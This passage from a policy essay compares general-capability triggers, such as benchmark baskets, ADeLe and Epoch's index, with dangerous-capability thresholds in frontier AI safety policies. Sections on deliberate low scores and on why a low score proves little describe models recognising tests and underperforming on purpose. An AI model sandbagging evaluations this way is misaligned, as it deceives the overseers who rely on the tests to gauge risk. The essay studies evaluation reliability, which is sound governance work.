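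Kearns (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. When a sample runs from tiny models to huge ones, size drives most of the differences in their scores. The first component then mostly tracks size, but the analyst labels it capability. Kearns built an alternative that separates size from ability, and it predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately. If the objection holds, a regulator's test results partly duplicate the parameter count, though the Llama and Qwen results show that the overlap is incomplete. The problem should also shrink if the regulator calculates the weights from large models only.

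### Abilities instead of benchmarks

Burden and colleagues reject simple averages of benchmark scores from the start. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and on some of them a model can get a third or more of the answers right by guessing. They propose to measure four underlying abilities, which they chose from a list of 14 inspired by research on human intelligence:

- attention and search, or finding what is relevant in a mass of material
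- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They measure these with a procedure called ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels). A language model first uses a written rubric to rate how much each test question demands of each ability. For instance, a simple sum buried in a long contract demands a lot of attention but little mathematics. The model being tested then answers the questions (the existing set has more than 16,000). For each ability, the evaluators group the questions by level of demand and leave out any that demand more of some other ability. The model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

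Unlike a fixed set of benchmarks, the scale can still be used when the questions change. If a model answers everything correctly, evaluators can add harder questions and rate them with the same rubric. Burden and colleagues would also like to calibrate the scale to people, so that one person in a thousand could answer a question at level 3 and one in 100,000 a question at level 5. Checking level 5 directly would mean testing about 100,000 people, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions. OpenAI's o1 already averages 5.33 on the uncalibrated scale, so the comparison with people would be least certain for the models that regulators most want to measure.

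### The choice of average

The four ability scores must be combined to reach a single decision, and Burden and colleagues compare three kinds of average for doing this. The arithmetic mean adds the four scores and divides by four. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root. The harmonic mean divides one by each score, adds the results, and divides four by that sum. The geometric mean penalises a low score more than the arithmetic mean does, and the harmonic mean penalises it most.

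| | Attention | Comprehension | Abstraction | Reasoning | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4.75 | 4.36 | 3.87 |
| Larch | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With a threshold of 4, Larch qualifies under every rule. Cedar qualifies on the arithmetic and geometric means but not on the harmonic mean. It fails if the rule requires a 4 in every domain but qualifies if three of the four domains are enough, an option Burden and colleagues suggest.

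In their real data, the choice of average hardly matters. Each model's three averages differ by no more than about 0.15, because each model was about equally good at all four abilities, so they consider the arithmetic mean a reasonable choice. The level of the threshold matters much more. They think 4.0 matches what people intuitively regard as a general-purpose model, and name GPT-4o as an example, though its arithmetic mean of 3.90 falls just short. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the kind of small model that a compute threshold overlooks, passes with 4.13, while Llama 3.1-405B fails with 3.73.

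Penalising weak spots makes sense for testing whether a model is general, but not for a trigger aimed at danger. Alder, the invented model from the first section that is dangerous in biology and weak elsewhere, and the harmless Birch both have an arithmetic mean of 50. Alder's geometric mean is only 46.7 and its harmonic mean 44.3, while Birch stays at 50 on both, so a regulator using either of these averages would rank the dangerous model below the harmless one. Counting a model as covered if it passes in any single domain would avoid this, but only if the dangerous domain is among those tested, and in that case the regulator is more or less testing for single hazards.

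### Saturated tests and deliberate low scores

Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark as saturated when the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. They would review the set of benchmarks and the threshold every six months. Before the study came out, they thought that one benchmark they had chosen, HumanEval, was plausibly saturated by May 2025 and that another, MMLU-Pro, was possibly close to saturation.

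By late 2026 the first four benchmarks probably no longer separate the leading models. On two of them, o3-mini had already scored 95% and 97% in early 2025. The other two had more room then, but models have improved for nearly two years since, and mislabelled questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. The SWE-Bench subset has only 50 tasks, so the score of a model that succeeds 80% of the time has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, which is probably wider than the gaps between the top models. MLE-Bench is therefore the best candidate of the six. The difficulty extends to newer tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

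How much saturation matters depends on where the threshold is. If the regulator wants to cover every model at least as good as GPT-4o, saturation is harmless, because a model with nearly full marks is clearly above the threshold. But the AI Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, so the threshold has to rise as they improve. Full marks on all four tests give a score of 4.90, and o3-mini already scored 3.11, so the tests will soon be unable to distinguish the best models from good ones.

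A developer might also try to avoid the duties by training its model to fail certain tests, or by testing it in a way that doesn't bring out its full ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to deter this, because customers see the same benchmark scores. They would also ban training on the test questions, specify exactly how to run each test, and let the regulator's own result override the developer's if the regulator's is substantially higher.

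Reputation seems the weakest of these protections. A developer could advertise a score from an elaborate set-up and report a lower one from a plain set-up to the regulator, and a model meant only for internal use has no customers to impress. Lowering a score on purpose would take little effort, since a tight token limit was enough to put DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, near the bottom of the list by accident. The regulator's power to repeat the test is therefore essential, and using it requires staff and access to the model. Developers can assess themselves only if the questions are public, but public questions end up in training data and inflate scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could keep some hidden test questions of its own.

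### From benchmark baskets to a capability index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index deals with saturation by linking many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model m scores on a benchmark b according to

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, α_b a measure of how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all these values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as other models connect them. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the published index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A regulator could set a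 threshold at 140, say, and keep it there while old benchmarks drop out and new ones come in.

The index also seems not very sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.95 between it and an index built from a different set of benchmarks, across 118 model versions. But Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. The index's benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight.

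The frontier-AI laws that the Center for Data Innovation surveys all count operations, and none uses such an index as its trigger. Anthropic (2026) also keeps a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in its legislative proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, and says only that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

The closest thing to an index trigger is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One way to cross its threshold for automated research is for the company to observe or expect "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The policy doesn't name an index. It uses this general measure to address a specific danger, AI that speeds up AI research.

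METR's attempt to estimate that rate, using Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, shows how hard such a trigger is to apply. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The threshold of 2 falls within both ranges. Ho and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried to detect a doubling in simulated data. Their method usually detected a real one within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without any acceleration. They recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation.

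"Double" may not mean anything definite here. The essay *General capability* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. If the units are partly a product of the statistical model, so is any rate measured in them. Outsiders also cannot easily check the result. Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

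## Thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities

A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a pathogen has to test for that ability directly and decide how much help would be too much. At least a dozen companies have published limits of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies and puts capability thresholds first among the components they share.

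### From a feared harm to a written threshold

To set a threshold for a dangerous capability, a developer starts with a harm scenario, such as a person with an undergraduate degree in biology who wants to release a dangerous virus and has no expert to ask. The developer then has to work out where that person would fail today and what a model would have to do to get them past that point. Developers use the term "uplift" for help beyond what people could manage without the model. Google uses this method in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to set what it calls Critical Capability Levels. It traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm.

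Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving the limit on uplift from a limit on risk. Some invented numbers show how that would go. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to make a certain weapon, that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and that society will accept at most one extra success in 50 years, or 0.02 a year. The sum is

Extra successes per year = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success

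so the chance of success may rise by 0.02 / 1,000, or 2 in 100,000. That takes it from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, and the threshold is a model that triples a novice's chances. But if 10,000 people try each year, the same limit allows a rise of only a fifth. Nobody has a good estimate of the number of attempts, which illustrates why Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform capability thresholds without settling them.

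Developers cannot directly measure the chance that someone would succeed in building a weapon with a model's help, since that would mean letting people build one. They instead use substitutes, such as automated biology tasks or red-teaming sessions in which people try to get dangerous help out of the model. Every substitute misses some of what determines success. For example, a model may write an excellent plan for a laboratory procedure that its reader lacks the manual skill to carry out.

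The developer also needs a safety margin, because models improve between rounds of tests. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning roughly that a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data) could grow sixfold and the model would still be below the threshold. Anthropic's current policy gives an example of a year's progress in which developers use three times as much compute three times as efficiently, a ninefold increase. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts just under ten months. Anthropic disclosed after adopting the 2023 policy that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. In October 2024, it replaced the number with informal estimates of how further progress would change the test results.

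Google leaves a margin by setting an "alert threshold" a little below each critical level. When a model reaches this threshold, Google examines the model more closely and draws up a response. If the company concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, the response may include moving the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test proved too easy, but it can also shrink the margin just when a model reaches the threshold.

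Finally, the safeguard has to block the route to harm described in the scenario. If the feared attacker is an ordinary user, the developer can filter the model's answers. But someone who steals the model's weights can remove the filters, so dangerous-capability thresholds usually come with security requirements too.

### The thresholds in force in late 2026

Anthropic's policy dates from July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Google's framework dates from April 2026 and was still its newest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026). The wording of OpenAI's cyber thresholds below comes from AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary that quotes them at length.

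| Threshold | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using weapons with catastrophic potential | None | Filters on answers, vetted exemptions, bug bounties, protection against theft |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | None | Equally strong protections over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on detecting the threat |
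| OpenAI, "High" | Meaningful help to a novice with a known threat | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating them against "reasonably hardened targets" | Risks "sufficiently minimized" before release |
| Google, "uplift level 1" | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm "at severe scale" | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks", adding expected harm at severe scale | "Security level 2+"; a reviewed safety case before outside release |

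OpenAI's "Critical" thresholds, already described, are above its "High" thresholds. Google also has a lower "tracked" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks that would be significant but not severe.

Anthropic defines its novel-weapons threshold in more detail than the table shows. The scenario involves a well-funded team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but lacks experts who number in the hundreds worldwide. The weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. These details make the scenario easier to picture, but someone still has to judge whether a model "can functionally substitute" for such an expert.

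A tester can observe whether a model gives correct instructions, but Google's wording also refers to expected harm at severe scale, which depends partly on how many people would follow the instructions and what defences those people would meet. In Koessler and colleagues' terms, Google has put much of a risk threshold inside a capability threshold. This keeps attention on the harm that matters, but nobody outside Google could apply the test from the text alone.

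The companies also measure uplift from different starting points. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline shows gradual increases that comparing each model with the last one can miss. If ten successive models each gave 20% more help than the one before, no single increase would look alarming, but the help would grow about sixfold overall.

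Companies compare their models with other recent models again when they choose safeguards. Under Google's framework, the added risk of a release is probably low if competitors' models are similarly capable and poorly protected. Google could therefore find that a model is over the threshold and still accept weaker safeguards because the same help is available elsewhere. Anthropic publishes its own plans beside more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, and explains that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. For novel weapons, it thinks the industry would probably need security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers, while its own plan promises protections at least as strong as its current ones. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. That may be right, but it means that crossing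 a threshold obliges Anthropic to do less than it believes the industry must do for safety.

Google sets the same intermediate level of security for biology and cyber, meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals, but its reasons depend on the nature of the harm. In biology, it argues that a leak would be very damaging because defences are hard to build, but that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be skilled at stealing it. In cyber, governments might well try to steal the model, but Google expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, and does not think the benefits of stronger security would outweigh the harm to innovation.

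### Deciding whether a model has crossed the biological threshold

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy allowed ordinary protections only for models whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Other models required a stricter package called AI Safety Level 3. Opus 4 had done better than earlier models on biological tests, and Anthropic decided that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. It therefore applied the stricter package, although it had not found that the model had crossed a threshold.

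This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, and an ambiguous result counts as a reason for safeguards. Anthropic could be cautious because its restrictions on answers blocked only certain tasks related to CBRN weapons, so people who used the model for anything else would hardly have noticed. A company that had to withdraw the whole model would find it much harder to act on uncertain evidence.

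Correctly finding that a model is dangerous does not protect anyone if the safeguards are switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026.

By 2026, most of the doubt about the threshold for known weapons was gone. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, records that the model had "likely crossed" this lower threshold and could save even experts substantial time. Mythos Preview came after Opus 4, so this does not show that Opus 4 had crossed it too. The open question for Anthropic's strongest models became whether they had crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

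Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model in the same family, shows how the company answers it. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, goes through the public evidence. Anthropic ran two main kinds of test before release:

- Experts and non-experts tried to get the model to help them with chemical and biological weapons, and experts judged the results.
- The model worked on an automated task in modelling and designing RNA sequences, which human participants had also attempted.

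Anthropic gave the most weight to the red-teaming. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 lacked the strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable sense of its own technical accuracy that a team would want from a leading specialist, and therefore placed the model below the threshold.

The comparison between the model and people on the RNA task was uneven because the people had a larger budget. Anthropic told them to spend no more than two or three hours on the task. The reviewers valued a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, so each person's attempt was worth $300 to $750. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, which were worth about $50 at the price of a related Anthropic model. These figures put the human budget at 6 to 15 times the model's token budget, though the reviewers estimated the overall gap at two to ten times. Models often do much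 better on hard problems with a larger budget, and this model had room to improve on the task. The reviewers asked Anthropic to publish scores at several budgets, which would show whether the result still depended on the token allowance.

The reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 is probably below the threshold, but they worry that the finding rests on so few people. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If three experts all conclude that a model could not replace a scarce specialist, that is weak evidence about what a larger group would conclude. If 30% of qualified experts would decide, after working with the model, that it could, a panel of three would include none of them about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34), and a panel of ten about 3% of the time.

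No outside organisation appears to have checked the finding before release either. Anthropic gave third parties a near-final version of the model to test for other dangers, such as acting autonomously, but disclosed no such testing for chemical and biological weapons. Its policy provides for outside review of its periodic risk reports in some circumstances, but that review can come months after a model's release.

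The decision mattered less than one might expect because Anthropic already treated Mythos 5.1 as able to help novices with known weapons, and the model had the corresponding safeguards. Crossing the higher threshold would mainly have extended those safeguards to more kinds of request.

### Restricting models for their cyber abilities

OpenAI used the same burden of proof for Astra in August 2026, with heavier consequences. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as "High" for cyber capability. After reviewing test results and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, so it slowed the model's release. Further tests soon persuaded the company that Astra did meet the threshold.

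Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold, but the company still restricted Claude Mythos over cyber risk. It limited access to a group of organisations that secure the most critical software, under Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and that vetted security professionals can apply for one of three levels of fuller access. An outsider cannot tell from the scaling policy which ability led to the Mythos restriction, or what evidence would lead Anthropic to lift it.

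Cyber restrictions also affect more innocent users than biological restrictions do. Someone who asks how to exploit a flaw in a program may well be trying to fix it, and an attacker's request would look the same. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters catch legitimate programming and says it is trying to reduce these errors. Vetting users avoids some of this harm because the developer can judge the person when the request is ambiguous, but it works less well for defenders without a security team to apply for them.

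Google has also turned to selective access. In September 2026 it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public over safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists a trusted-access scheme called Fairwind among the model's safeguards.

### Why a low score proves little

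Tests for dangerous capabilities tend to err by missing dangerous models. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do it, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave it poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools.

When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it reported that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. It considered it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated its models' abilities, and it began tracking the gaps. The revised policy it adopted that October required testers to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. This standard is right but hard to meet, because a company tests a model for weeks, while its users have months or years to discover what it can do.

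Google acknowledges in its framework that adversaries may try much harder to draw out a dangerous ability than Google does when assessing the risk, and concludes that its tests must be conservative. It tries to test each model with suitable tools and plenty of computing time, so that the results reflect the products people are likely to build with it.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes. Both warnings concern tests of whether a model would sabotage its developer's work. For a weapons threshold, awareness matters only if the model also underperforms. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a separate heading for awareness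 and deliberate underperformance in its CBRN assessment, but not in its cyber assessment.

Better tests can reduce both problems but not remove them. A trial in which people work with the model on a long task is probably harder for the model to recognise as a test than a list of exam questions, and it is closer to the harm scenario. It is also slower, and a model could still hide an ability by giving slightly worse advice throughout. Outside testers bring different methods and have less reason to hope for a low score. Google's report describes independent testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation.

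### Who judges, how soon and at what cost

Even with perfect tests, the developer would have to decide whether the help they revealed was "significant", "meaningful" or "sufficient". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold vague and objects that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. OpenAI's text gives automation only as an example of how a model might remove bottlenecks, so a company could read the threshold more strictly and count a large boost to human hackers, but it could also defend not counting it. The commentary also says it is unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse would have to provide.

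Anthropic replies that precise tests fixed in advance would be worse. Its first policy specified some, and the company found that such tests can miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early. Its best tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Since October 2024 it has relied instead on a reasoned case about each model. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Google likewise admits that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

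The defence of flexibility is reasonable, but it depends on someone else being able to challenge the result. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk from automated research and found that the published argument did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic can also rewrite the thresholds. It revised the one for novel weapons in May 2026, a few months before it assessed Mythos 5.1. The corresponding 2025 threshold concerned help to moderately resourced state programmes, while the new one concerns replacing scarce experts. Anthropic said the new threshold tracks the threat better, and it may well do so, but results from before and after the change are no longer measured against the same threshold.

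Test results can also arrive after people have begun to use the model. Google requires a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, and its safeguards against misuse apply only to outside releases. It considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. For Astra, 25 days passed between OpenAI's first warning and the date by which it had confirmed the result. OpenAI acted on the warning before confirming it, which is the best available response to a slow test but would not have helped if the first warning had come after release.

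The cost rises with every domain added, because developers learn little about one danger from testing for another. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes separate threat models, assessments and outside testing for CBRN (about 12 pages), cyber (about 7) and manipulation (about 15). Ten specialists working one 40-hour week would cost between $60,000 and $100,000 at the hourly rates in the review of Mythos 5.1, which would strain a small developer's budget but not Anthropic's or Google's. By comparison, the general benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues favour cost about $1,000 each. A shortage of experts may be a bigger constraint than money, since few people know enough about novel chemical weapons to judge a model's advice.

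To save effort, Google gives later versions of a model a lighter check, partly with automated benchmarks, unless their abilities have grown materially. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 also want more automated tests, aimed at the steps where weapon-makers now get stuck. They found no new automated test for novel weapons in Anthropic's assessments since May 2026. Such tests would be cheaper and faster than panels of experts, but they become less useful as models improve. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged being less confident about an unreleased model than about earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests had stopped registering improvements.

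## Which trigger errs less if capability has many dimensions

The argument against general-capability triggers starts from the premise that a model's capability has several dimensions, and that each hazard depends on some of them more than on others. A general score combines these dimensions into one number, so it puts some models on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, the invented models Alder and Birch have very different biology scores but equal averages, so both fall on the same side of any threshold based on the average.

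The conclusion that a general score makes some mistakes is correct but weak, because domain tests make mistakes too, and a rule-maker needs to know which trigger makes more. That depends on how strongly each dangerous ability correlates with the general score across real models, which the premises don't establish. If the best general models were always the best at biology too, a general score would rank them correctly for biological risk, however many dimensions capability had.

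### How many dimensions there are

Researchers have not settled how many dimensions capability has. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single general dimension dominates results on 39 benchmarks, but that a smaller pattern remains after removing it. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 96 configurations of frontier models (each a model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the standard rules for counting dimensions kept only one. When Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven, three dimensions gave better predictions than one under the statistical methods that fitted best, though the advantage was modest and reversed under another family of methods.

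Zhu also lists earlier studies that found three dimensions in one set of models and eight in another, and notes that the count depends as much on the analyst's stopping rule as on the data. Together, these findings only just support the first premise, because there is more than one dimension but the first is much larger than the rest.

The premise about hazards has better support, but it also counts against domain-specific triggers. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) compares that model with the weaker Nova Pro. Nova Premier scored higher on cybersecurity knowledge but no better on practical hacking challenges. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) similarly distinguishes finding software flaws from writing code that exploits them. Claude Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing exploits, but earlier models were already very good at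 finding flaws. A single cyber score therefore also averages different skills and can hide a dangerous one.

### A thousand models

Suppose 1,000 models each have a general score and a level of one dangerous ability, and the two are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and the relationship between them is linear). The regulator flags the 100 models with the highest general scores, while the 50 models with the highest levels of the dangerous ability are actually dangerous. The flagging threshold is therefore 1.28 standard deviations above the average general score, and the danger line is 1.645 standard deviations above the average level of the dangerous ability.

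Take a model whose dangerous ability is y. If the correlation is ρ, its general score is most likely to be near ρy, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). The chance that the trigger misses it is

P(missed) = Φ((1.28 − ρy) / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. For a model two standard deviations above average in the dangerous ability, the chance is 12% at a correlation of 0.9 and 54% at 0.6. Averaging over all 50 dangerous models gives the following results.

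| Correlation | Dangerous models caught | Missed | Share missed | Needless catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 7 | 14% | 57 |
| 0.8 | 35 | 15 | 29% | 65 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 26 | 52% | 76 |
| 0 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 95 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the trigger misses more than half of the dangerous models, and three-quarters of the models it catches are harmless. Even with a perfect correlation, it would catch 50 harmless models, because the regulator flags 100 models and only 50 are dangerous.

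A domain test also makes errors. If it misses 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones, it misses 5 dangerous models and wrongly flags 38 harmless ones, which is better than the general trigger does at either correlation. The regulator could lower the general threshold until it also missed only 5. At a correlation of 0.9, the general trigger would then flag about 120 models, 75 of them harmless. At 0.6, it would flag about 430, about 385 of them harmless.

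But the result depends on how good the domain test is. If the test overlooked 20% of dangerous models, it would miss 10, while the general trigger at a correlation of 0.9 would miss only 7. The table also applies to domain tests, since they are proxies for real ability too. A written biology exam that correlates at 0.8 with how much a model actually helps in a laboratory would do worse than a general score that correlates at 0.9. This could happen because a novice in a laboratory may need patient troubleshooting more than obscure facts.

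Domain-specific triggers can also wrongly flag more models when there are several hazards to test for. If four domain tests each wrongly flag 4% of harmless models and their errors are independent, together they flag about 15% of models with none of the four abilities. A general trigger set at the top 10% of models never flags more than 10% of them, regardless of the number of hazards.

### How often domain tests err

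The error rates in the example are invented, and no one has measured the true ones, which would require knowing which models are really dangerous. There is evidence that one source of error is testing models with too few tokens. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when it raised their budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures. The 8% is a share of tasks, so the effect on a model near a threshold could be larger or smaller.

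Measurements of capability are noisy when a model gets only a few attempts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed a simulated cyberattack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten with their safeguards switched off. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The measured gap also depends on how the test is scored. Kimi K3 completed the attack about a sixth as often as the best models, but on average it got about 60% as far as the leading American ones.

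Biology tests can err in both directions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory. A model can also solve some genetic-sequence benchmarks using simple statistics such as sequence length. A domain trigger built on such a benchmark would catch models that had learned very little biology.

### How closely dangerous abilities follow the general score

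In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct measurement. They calculated a general capability score for 26 chat models and compared it with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The last column converts their rank correlations to Pearson correlations and applies them to the 1,000 models above.

| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute | Dangerous models missed at these correlations |
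|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 | about 17% |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 | about 19% |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 | about 26% |

Compute did about as well as the general score, which is better than one would expect given that Mertens and colleagues found compute explained only a third of the variation in scores. The likely reason is again the wide range of models, since Ren and colleagues' sample includes one with half a billion parameters and another with 70 billion. Epoch AI similarly warns that benchmarks covering a wide span of release dates tend to show higher correlations.

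This matters because regulators rarely need help telling a tiny model from a huge one. If the models under consideration have general scores half as spread out as those of all models, a correlation of 0.9 across the full range falls to about 0.72 among them. A trigger that flags the top 10% of this group by general score would miss about 40% of the group's most dangerous 5%. Similarly, in Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main dimension, and removing its effect reduced that dimension's share of the variation common to the benchmarks by 15 percentage points.

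More recent correlations mostly concern ordinary abilities. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, but none of the categories covers a hazardous capability. Its general index correlates with individual benchmarks at a median of 0.90, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96, though these figures are raised by the index's use of each of those benchmarks as an input. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*.

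On that cyber index in June 2026, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On one demanding test of complete cyber operations, Mythos Preview succeeded 29% of the time, while Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both strong general models, scored zero. These results don't measure the correlation between cyber and general scores, and a model can be ahead on cyber because it is ahead on everything. But a general score would have been a poor guide to the gap between these three models, and a score of zero on a hard test does not indicate how soon the next model will pass it.

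Across broadly trained language models of very different sizes, general capability scores seem to have a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9 with hazardous textbook knowledge. The correlation is probably lower for practical skills and among models close to the frontier. At these levels, a general score is useful for deciding whose models to test, but it is wrong too often to justify heavy obligations by itself.

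Samples like these cannot show whether the correlation would hold for a different kind of model. It exists partly because most of the models come from companies that train on very broad data to sell an all-round product, and developers can break it on purpose. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a method of "unlearning" that lowered a model's WMDP scores while largely preserving its general ability. A developer could also train a small model heavily in one dangerous field. In addition, a correlation across 26 models mostly describes those in the middle rather than the extreme few that a regulator cares about.

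### Hard cases

A general score fails most clearly on narrow biology models. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 models that work on DNA or RNA sequences instead of human language. Such models cannot be tested on general knowledge, so their general score is zero or undefined. Epoch AI cautions that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their field. The AI Act has a similar gap in law. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026), which discusses a protein-design model, argues that a model must count as general-purpose before its hazards matter under the Act.

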